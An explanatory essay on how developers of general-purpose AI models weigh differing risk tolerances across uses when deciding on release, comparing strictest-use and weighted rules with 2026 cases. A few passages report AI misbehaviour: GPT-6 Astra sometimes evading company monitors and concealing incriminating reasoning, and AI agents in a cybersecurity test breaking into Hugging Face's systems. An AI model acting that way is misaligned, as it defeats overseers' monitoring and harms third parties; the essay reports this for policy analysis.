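# Combining different risk tolerances into one release decision for a general-purpose AI model

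## Why one release has to serve uses with different risk limits

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing computer code, explaining medical results, making conversation and looking for security flaws in software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must decide whether to make each model they train available, to whom, and with what safeguards. This release decision is awkward because people accept more risk in some uses than in others, while the developer has only one model to release.

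Suppose four people use the same model. A patient enters blood test results and asks whether to see a doctor. A programmer asks why a payment page keeps crashing. A fifteen-year-old describes a miserable week at school. A security tester, hired by a bank to attack its systems before criminals do, asks for weak points in the login code. All four requests run through the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Health questions like the patient's are common. Healthcare made up more than 5% of all messages to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask it health questions.

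### Why the limits differ

Risk is usually defined as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer, a regulator or society accepts in a given use. Older industries state theirs as numbers, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

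Uses differ partly in how bad the harm can be. A bug in a payment page usually wastes somebody's afternoon, but bad advice about chest pain can kill a person, and an attack on a hospital's network could kill many at once. Regulators often set one limit for the death of an individual and another for the deaths of many people in a single event. These limits are judgements, and regulators disagreed widely about the second kind long before AI. For an event that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly likelihoods that run from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations, which is a 100,000-fold difference.

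Who gets hurt also matters. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits where the people exposed are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Some regimes accept a risk if the people who bear it have agreed to it. The programmer knows the code may be wrong and can test it, so has more or less agreed. The teenager may not realise there is a risk, and the customers of a bank robbed with the model's help had no say in it. The programmer can also undo the damage by going back to yesterday's version of the code, but a patient can't recover the months lost to a false reassurance, and nobody can reverse the theft of a database.

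The most important distinction for a release decision is between error, where a user wants a good answer and gets a bad one, and misuse, where a user gets the answer they wanted and does harm with it. Harm in medical use is mostly error, and harm in security use is mostly misuse. Progress affects the two in opposite ways, because a more capable model misreads fewer blood tests but also finds more flaws in login code for anyone who asks. They also require different evidence. A developer can measure error by putting thousands of typical medical questions to a model and counting the mistakes, but the amount of misuse depends on how many people outside the laboratory mean harm, how skilled they are and how well everyone else has prepared. The distinction is not always clear, since a question about which medicines are dangerous together may come from a worried carer or a poisoner.

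For misuse, the quantity to estimate is uplift, the added ability to do harm that a model gives a person beyond what they could get elsewhere. Instructions that any search engine returns provide no uplift. Marginal risk is a broader concept, covering any risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Koessler and colleagues advise stating it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The result also depends on the baseline, and developers use different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If every company compares its model with the last release, each increase in risk can look small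 while the total risk keeps rising.

### Why the uses share one decision

A vehicle maker facing limits this far apart would build different vehicles. An AI developer can build different products around a model, such as a coding tool and a health service, but they all use the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, covers concerns as varied as help with biological weapons, attacks on software, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and political bias.

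A developer cannot easily train in the skills it wants and leave out the ones it fears. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to break into software. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to work overnight on a way to take control of a machine remotely, and had a complete, working attack by morning. This is one company's account of its own models, but it gives a strong reason to expect that holding back a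 model's ability to attack software would also hold back some of its ability to program.

Abilities like these are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Often the same request could serve either, so the developer has to guess the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them.

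Any safeguard that checks only the words will therefore block some harmless requests, which are called false positives, and let through some requests that it should block. The share of requests that it should block but lets through is called the leak rate. Some of these get through because the user has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges risky. A developer can make false positives less disruptive with a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers connected with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

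Conventional risk management offers little help here because it starts from a product's intended use. The figure of one in a billion flight-hours makes sense for an airliner only because everyone knows what an airliner is for. Ziosi and colleagues observe that general-purpose systems do not fit into any single category of use, and that most organisations do not list the ways people might misuse their systems. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, ask developers to identify the uses, misuses and abuses they can reasonably foresee, to set risk tolerances, and to check both whenever they decide whether to go ahead. A developer who follows this sensible advice still has to make a single decision that covers a long list of uses and several limits.

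In practice, the leading developers seldom write their limits as levels of risk. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a dangerous field at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on these thresholds for now, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating what will happen once millions of people have it. But capability thresholds don't account for how many people will ask for dangerous help, or who they are. They also don't protect the patient who gets bad advice, because that harm comes from something the model cannot do.

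### The ways to release a model

The developer has some choice over how much a single release decision has to cover. If it publishes the model's trained parameters as open weights, anyone can run and alter the model. The patient, the teenager and the burglar all receive the same model, and the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone run a classifier alongside them.

The alternative is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model through a hosted service it controls, so that it can limit, monitor and withdraw use. Anthropic has done all three with Fable 5. The classifiers limit what users can get from the model. At launch, the company required 30-day retention of all traffic to help it detect attacks. It later suspended all access to the model, then restored it. A hosted service also comes with a usage policy, the developer's rules on what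 customers may do with the model.

A developer can narrow the service further, to a vetted group. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partner organisations, including maintainers of important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. The choice of audience changed which risks counted. Anthropic still tested for user wellbeing and political bias, but described those tests as less relevant because so few people would have the model. With no teenagers among the users, the limit for teenagers hardly matters. But ordinary programmers and patients also went without the model, largely because of what it could do in security.

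Tiered access combines these arrangements by giving different users different capabilities of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders. Anthropic has continued the practice with Fable 5.2, the version on general sale in November 2026. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes safeguards and fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, with verification programmes through which security teams and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI similarly provides GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for general use and more precise ones for verified defensive work.

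### An invented example

A small example with invented numbers helps show where the possible answers differ. A developer expects the following from every million sessions if it releases its model to everyone on the same terms.

| Use | Sessions per million | Harm units per 1,000 sessions | Tolerance (harm units per 1,000 sessions) | Benefit units per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
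| Consumer chat | 300,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Medical | 80,000 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Security, all users | 20,000 | 19 | 5 | 40 |
| *Security: professionals who could be verified* | 5,000 | 4 | – | – |
| *Security: everyone else* | 15,000 | 24 | – | – |

The last two rows split the security sessions into 5,000 by professionals whose identity the developer could verify and 15,000 by everyone else. The first group produces 4 units of harm per thousand sessions and the second produces 24. Together they produce 20 plus 360 units over 20,000 sessions, which gives the average of 19 per thousand. The example also uses one unit to measure both a missed diagnosis and a stolen database, and many people would dispute that this is possible.

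Other industries have combined several risk limits into one. American rocket launches used to face separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, the industry moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total as before. This was fairly easy because all three dangers came from the same launch and were measured on the same scale. The harms of a general-purpose model don't come from a single event or share a scale. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time, with no overall verdict or only an implicit one, and that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

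There are four main views on how to handle uses with different risk limits. Under the strictest-use rule, the developer releases the model only if it stays within the tolerance of every use. Under the weighted rule, the developer adds up the harm across all uses, weighted by how much people use the model for each, and releases it if the total is within an overall limit or the benefits outweigh the harm. Supporters of tiered access would give different users different capabilities of the same model instead of making one decision for everyone. The fourth view is that governments should regulate each use where it happens, such as in a clinic or a bank, rather than regulate the model itself.

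## The view that the strictest use should decide

To write the strictest-use rule as a calculation, let h stand for the expected harm in a use and t for the tolerance, both over the same number of sessions. The developer divides h by t for each use and releases the model only if the largest ratio is at most 1:

max(h₁/t₁, h₂/t₂, …, hₙ/tₙ) ≤ 1

In the invented example, coding causes 0.5 units of harm per thousand sessions against a tolerance of 2, which gives a ratio of 0.25. The ratio is 0.2 for consumer chat, 2 for medical use and 3.8 for security. Since the largest ratio is 3.8, the developer can't release the model. Even if security use caused no harm, the developer still couldn't release it, because medical use would be at twice its limit.

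The calculation leaves out benefits and the number of sessions. Security makes up 2% of sessions in the example, and it would still block the release at 0.002%.

The result depends on how the developer divides up the uses. There is some case for counting security testing as a kind of coding, since both involve reading code and looking for faults. The merged use would cause 680 units of harm over 620,000 sessions, or about 1.1 per thousand, well within coding's tolerance of 2. If the developer instead splits the security users into professionals and everyone else, and keeps the tolerance of 5 for both groups, the professionals' rate is 0.8 per thousand and everyone else's is 4.8, compared with 3.8 for the two together. Merging uses can hide a failure that splitting them would expose, so anyone who adopts the rule should settle the list of uses before seeing the test results.

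### Why one use should be able to stop a release

The case for the rule starts from irreversible harms. A developer whose model gives poor spreadsheet advice will hear complaints and can fix the model. If the model helps someone spread a new disease, fixing it afterwards does not help people who are already ill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, reflects the same concern. OpenAI gives a field its closest attention only if the worst harm there would strike at once or leave no practical remedy. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, severe and out of reach without advanced AI.

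Lack of consent is another argument for the rule. The victims of an attack that a model makes easier never agreed to the risk, and some of them may never have used the model. Programmers can't consent on the victims' behalf, however much time the model saves them.

It is also unclear how the benefits of safe uses could make up for a catastrophe. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Defenders of the rule can accept that faster programming is valuable and still hold that some losses are too large for such gains to offset.

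*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) applies this thinking to AI companies. It argues that developers need thresholds for intolerable risk, and that refusing to release a model must be an option when it approaches one. It also argues that each threshold should include a margin of safety because tests can miss things. For example, a developer that wanted a twofold margin would release a model only if its largest ratio were at most 0.5.

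Newman and colleagues recommend thresholds in eight categories, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The argument from irreversible harm is much weaker for the last three. Discrimination does serious damage, but a developer can often measure it after release and reduce it. And if any of eight categories can block a model, developers will have to withhold many models or set the thresholds so high that they have little effect.

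Withholding a model can also lead to harm that nobody can undo. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports Google's claim that its new model found a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed, in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The patients whose personal information was exposed had not agreed to that risk, and if criminals find such a flaw first and steal the data, the hospitals can't get it back. Irreversibility therefore supports the rule only where the worst result of releasing is much worse than the worst result of waiting. That is easy to believe of a model that could help start a pandemic, but less obvious in software security, where the same skill is used to find flaws and repair them.

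### Company policies and the European code

The capability thresholds in the leading developers' policies can have much the same effect as the strictest-use rule, because reaching the threshold in a single field can hold back the release of the whole model.

OpenAI's policy covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a route with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a High model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or carry out the whole production process without a human.

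At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation. The group is supposed to consider the model's capability, the harm it could lead to, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The main feature of the strictest-use rule is that benefits in other uses don't count, so excellent medical answers can't make up for inadequate cybersecurity safeguards.

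But OpenAI applies the rule to only three fields. Medicine isn't one of them, so the medical ratio of 2 in the invented example would not trigger the policy. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through other policies. The company decides both which uses can block a release and whether they do. It may also relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, which is an appeal to marginal risk.

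Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise deals with severe risks from highly capable models. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, dates the latest version to April 2026 and describes it as built around "critical capability levels", Google's term for capability thresholds. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, staff must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before the model becomes generally available. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reaches separate conclusions on weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The newsletter's main complaint is that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

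Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, which it promoted as the world's best coding model. Anthropic's tests had found substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. Newman and colleagues report that Anthropic did not consider this a major new risk but still added protections against jailbreaks and against theft of the model's weights. The model that programmers used therefore had safeguards adopted largely because of biological risk.

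Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Developers who sign it must set criteria for judging whether each of these risks is acceptable, usually based on what the model can do. They must add a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that work less well than expected. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

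The strictest-use rule requires every risk to pass separately. The requirement on overall risk is more demanding, because several risks that are each just within their limits could together be too high. The code lets developers choose the criteria but gives them less freedom over which risks to consider. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. That framework covers harmful manipulation, although the company had dropped persuasion from its own list of risks a year earlier.

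### Three models held back in 2026

According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the system card, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill in cybersecurity, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to. Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and outside testers found it was the first model to complete their private simulated attack from start to finish. Anthropic said the model's large increase in capabilities was its reason for not making it generally available.

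The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI delayed it as a general precaution because it did not know how easily produced text would affect the world, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had a specific concern, that anyone with a credit card could get previously unknown ways to attack every major operating system and browser. The comparison suggests that the strictest-use rule is reasonable when a developer can identify a specific danger. A developer that can only guess at the harm in a use can't work out a meaningful ratio, and may withhold a model that is harmless.

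Anthropic did not say what would lead it to lift the restriction. It said that what it learned would inform the release of later models and their safeguards, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted at the time that the company had announced no plans for a commercial release. Anthropic eventually built a different product. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed its Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. The first of them, Fable 5, went on general sale in June with the classifiers already described.

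GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a capability threshold delaying a model. Two events slowed its development. In one, in the summer of 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's.

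On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, along with its largest planned training run. That run restarted on 28 August.

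OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Expert testers had watched Astra build an attack that took over a computer as soon as its browser opened a file. The model had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. In the same document, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for release. On cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI had added stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky, and monitoring that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without permission. It also limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to admit more defenders later. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

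It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Its framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August it still described the update as planned, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could fairly reply that Astra's rating was provisional at that point. But the full halt never took effect, because OpenAI confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same document.

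OpenAI also released Astra with known weaknesses. The *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to, and is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI judged this acceptable partly because Astra was also less likely to break security and safety restrictions. That judgment may be right, but nobody outside the company can check it against a stated limit.

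Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). At first it released the model only to defenders, giving its own teams and trusted outsiders in its Fairwind Program a version without cybersecurity safeguards. Zorz reports that the company considered a phased release necessary for safety and was still adjusting the safeguards in response to early testers. Before the broad release, it was strengthening protections against misuse in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for early access to new models.

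Google's condition for wider access was vaguer than OpenAI's. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would expand access once it was convinced the model was robust enough, starting with subscribers to its most expensive plan. Google gave no date beyond "soon". Gemini 4 has since reached the public.

In all three cases, concern about cybersecurity delayed a model that most customers would have used for something else. The system card for Mythos Preview covers suicide and political bias, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers health questions and users under 18, but neither company gave any of these as a reason for holding its model back. The evidence comes mostly from the companies, and a limited launch can also suit a developer that is short of computing power or wants publicity. Still, Astra's delay is hard to dismiss as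 marketing, because OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

### Open weights

OpenAI could release Astra largely because people use it through a service that OpenAI runs. Under its framework, the company can argue in three ways that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out monitoring and restricted access. It also undermines the refusals, since anyone with enough skill can retrain the model to stop refusing.

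A developer that wants to publish a model must therefore calculate the ratio as if there were no safeguards. Suppose the safeguards on a hosted service reduced the harm from security use in the example from 19 units to 5, bringing the ratio to 1. Publishing the weights would return the ratio to 3.8. The developer could not reduce it again by adding a classifier, banning accounts or reserving the dangerous abilities for professionals, because every way of separating the uses after publication depends on control it has given up.

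Open release also calls for a larger safety margin. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding tools and techniques that get more out of a model. A developer can respond by tightening the safeguards on a hosted service, but if it publishes the weights, it has to allow in advance for what others will discover over the following years. OpenAI's framework therefore provides for testing a model after further training if the company plans to publish the weights, and lists publication among the changes that can require a new assessment.

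OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of its two gpt-oss language models. Its researchers tried to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do with them. They trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with closed models and other open-weight models. The trained model was still less capable than one of OpenAI's closed models, which was itself below the High threshold in both fields. It might have added slightly to what other open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

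Testing the most dangerous version against a fixed threshold is a sensible way to apply the strictest-use rule to open weights. The comparison with other open models is an argument about marginal risk, and it would be weak if those models were already too dangerous. The study also describes what one team could do with 2025 methods, and nobody can recall the weights if later methods work better.

Developers have continued to publish capable models. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced a family of open models in April 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, and promoted them for writing code offline and for agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks in several steps. Six months later, Google planned to offer Gemini 4 Argon to subscribers and paying developers through services it controls. A company that followed the strictest-use rule would publish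 some models and keep its strongest one on a hosted service, but so would a company that simply wanted to charge for its best product.

### When a rare use holds back the rest

The obvious objection to the rule is that it can withhold a model from everyone because of a rare use. In the example, coding and consumer chat make up 90% of sessions and cause at most a quarter of the harm that people would tolerate in them. Under the rule, those users go without the model because of the other 10%. Similarly, in September 2026, people who wanted Argon for programming or office work had to wait while Google strengthened its protections against hackers and weapon-makers.

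Supporters of the rule can reply that the ratio applies to the model as people will use it, with its safeguards in place. A developer whose ratio is too high can try to lower it and apply the rule again. In the example, the developer would have to remove about 74% of the harm from security sessions and half from medical ones. Recent experience gives this reply some support. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after raising the alarm, and about two months separated Mythos Preview from Fable 5. But OpenAI and Anthropic are rich companies with a strong commercial reason to get their safeguards working. A small developer might not be able to afford the monitoring. The reply hardly works for an open-weight model.

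The improvement in Astra's refusals gives a rough idea of what safeguards can achieve. The share of jailbreak attempts that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of about 79%. If harm fell by the same proportion, the security ratio in the example would go from 3.8 to about 0.8, and security would pass. Harm would probably fall by less, because a determined attacker can keep trying until something works. OpenAI allows for this in some of its tests by counting the defence as a success only if the model resists every attempt in a series.

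Safeguards also put some of the burden back on people with harmless uses. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A programmer whose task stops halfway is better off than one with no model, but is still inconvenienced because of a risk that comes from other people.

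The reply is weakest for medicine. Classifiers and identity checks can block people who mean harm, but the patient in the example means no harm and gets a wrong answer. The developer could improve the model's medical knowledge, which may take a long time, or have the model refuse every medical question. The calculation treats a refusal as harmless, so the medical ratio would fall from 2 to zero, and the model would pass on medicine without helping any patients. Some of those patients would have learned from a correct answer that they needed to see a doctor, and the strictest-use rule cannot account for that loss.

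## The view that harms and benefits should be weighed across all uses

Unlike the strictest-use rule, the weighted rule counts the loss to patients who go without a useful answer. Its supporters hold two versions, which compare the total harm with different things.

### Two ways to add up the uses

The first version compares the total harm with the total that the tolerances allow. Let n stand for the thousands of sessions in a use, with h and t as before for the harm and the tolerance per thousand sessions. The developer releases the model if

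n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + … ≤ n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …

The second version ignores the tolerances and compares harm with benefit. With b for the benefit per thousand sessions, the developer releases the model if

n₁(b₁ − h₁) + n₂(b₂ − h₂) + … > 0

For every million sessions, the invented example gives these totals:

| Use | Harm | Harm the tolerance allows | Benefit | Benefit less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 300 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 5,700 |
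| Consumer chat | 60 | 300 | 900 | 840 |
| Medical | 160 | 80 | 1,200 | 1,040 |
| Security | 380 | 100 | 800 | 420 |
| Total | 900 | 1,680 | 8,900 | 8,000 |

Both versions support release. In the first, the model causes 900 units of harm in total, which is below the allowance of 1,680. Harm in medicine and security exceeds the limits for those uses, but harm in coding is 900 units below what programmers would tolerate, which offsets the excess. In the second, the model produces 8,000 units more benefit than harm.

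The second version is far more permissive. Security use could cause 419 units of harm per thousand sessions, about 84 times its tolerance, before the total fell to zero. But unlike the strictest-use rule, this version gives the same result however the developer labels the uses, because the same harms and benefits go into the total.

Risk management standards differ on whether benefits should be counted. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations that defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk only in terms of harm.

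### Why refusing to release also has a cost

The best argument for weighing harms against benefits comes from *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, which Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1980. The same five researchers published a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981. They argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option brings some risk along with its other drawbacks and benefits. No level of risk is therefore acceptable in itself, because whether people should accept it depends on the alternatives.

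Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, illustrates this with driving. Someone who has decided to drive home may accept more risk by passing a slow car if it saves enough time, or less risk by waiting until well after the bars close if waiting is little trouble. Fischhoff also cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which surveyed the health risks that Americans face and the standards that various institutions apply to them. The agency found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases, and concluded that whether a risk is acceptable may depend on the activity's advantages and the alternatives, as well as on how severe, reversible and voluntary the risk is.

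One alternative for an AI developer is to withhold the model, but this also harms people. In the example, it would prevent 160 units of medical harm but lose 1,200 units of medical benefit. Withholding a model can also lose security benefits, as the flaw that Gemini 4 Argon found in hospital software suggests. The people harmed by withholding are harder to identify than those harmed by a release, because nobody can point to the patient an unreleased model would have helped. Supporters of weighing think this makes developers and regulators too cautious.

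The developer could also release the model later with better safeguards. Suppose people would use the model for twelve months, at a million sessions a month, before a better one replaced it. Releasing it immediately would produce 12 × 8,000 = 96,000 units of net benefit. Now suppose that a month of extra work would reduce the harm from security use from 380 units a month to 100, the tolerance for that use. The developer would then get eleven months at 8,280 units each, or 91,080 in total. Because this is less than 96,000, the developer should release now and improve the safeguards as it goes. On this view, a delay like the 27 days before the release of GPT-6 Astra makes sense only if an early release risked something much worse than the usual harms.

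Companies have talked for years about weighing risks against benefits. In 2018 Google promised that, where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further, stating the aim that the benefits of the company's models should exceed their harms for the world at large. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy doesn't require a calculation, so outsiders can read Anthropic's reasons but can't recalculate the balance themselves. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision.

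Koessler and colleagues recommend considering benefits earlier, when setting a limit, so that a more valuable activity gets a looser one. Some regulators say benefits should not count once a risk exceeds the unacceptable level, but Koessler and colleagues take this to apply to using a limit, not to setting it. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to find benefits that happen to justify a model it has already built. In the example, security has both the highest benefit and the highest tolerance, which is what this approach might produce. But a developer that set its tolerances this way and then used the benefits to justify exceeding them would be counting the same benefits twice.

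Few regulators have derived their limits from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits, and most seem to have copied other industries or countries. Shipping regulators, however, worked out how much benefit society should get for each expected death. They used aviation as their model because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and they estimated the benefits from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it may leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries. Revenue would also undervalue a free answer that prompts someone to go to hospital in time. Koessler and colleagues still think AI may need its own comparison of costs and benefits, since there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

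### Counting only the added risk

If acceptability depends on the alternatives, a developer should also consider its model's marginal risk by asking what people could do without the model. Withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can use another that is just as good.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this idea as the basis for its 2024 report on open weights. The report's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for counting a risk or benefit as marginal. It must be greater when the weights are widely available than when the developer keeps them private. It must be greater than with less capable AI or other technology, such as a search engine. And it must go beyond what open models already on the internet allow, because a government can't take those back. Supporters of a marginal approach included Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the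 Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time.

NTIA made the comparison to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model's weights should have stayed private may come only after their release.

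AI companies use marginal risk to take account of their competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's less protected model, but it must first confirm rigorously that such a model exists and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

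Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. An earlier version committed the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues in the current version that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, notes that Risk Reports give the company a way to warn about the level of risk across the industry.

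The policy becomes stricter when Anthropic has no close competitor. If the company has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model capable of automating AI research, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This is consistent, because a company without rivals can't argue that the danger would exist anyway. But the promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.

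The main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose that security use of today's models causes 5 units of harm per thousand sessions, which is exactly the tolerance, and that developers accept a new model if it causes at most 10% more harm than the previous one. If each release adds the full 10%, the tenth will cause about 13 units of harm (5 × 1.1¹⁰). Every release would have passed, but the last would cause more than two and a half times the tolerable harm.

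A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in making a biological weapon with the help available from the tools of 2021, so its own later models don't raise the baseline. Anthropic suggests using the best models of 2023 as the baseline for help with new biological and chemical weapons. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. By 2030, a model could fail the test because of abilities that a dozen other models already had, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

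Two developers can also use each other as an excuse. Suppose each has a model that would cause 380 units of security harm if released alone, and that releasing both would cause 400. Each developer expects the other to go ahead, so each calculates that its own release would add only 20. Both release their models, and neither accepts responsibility for the remaining 360 units. Koessler and colleagues worry that each developer will behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

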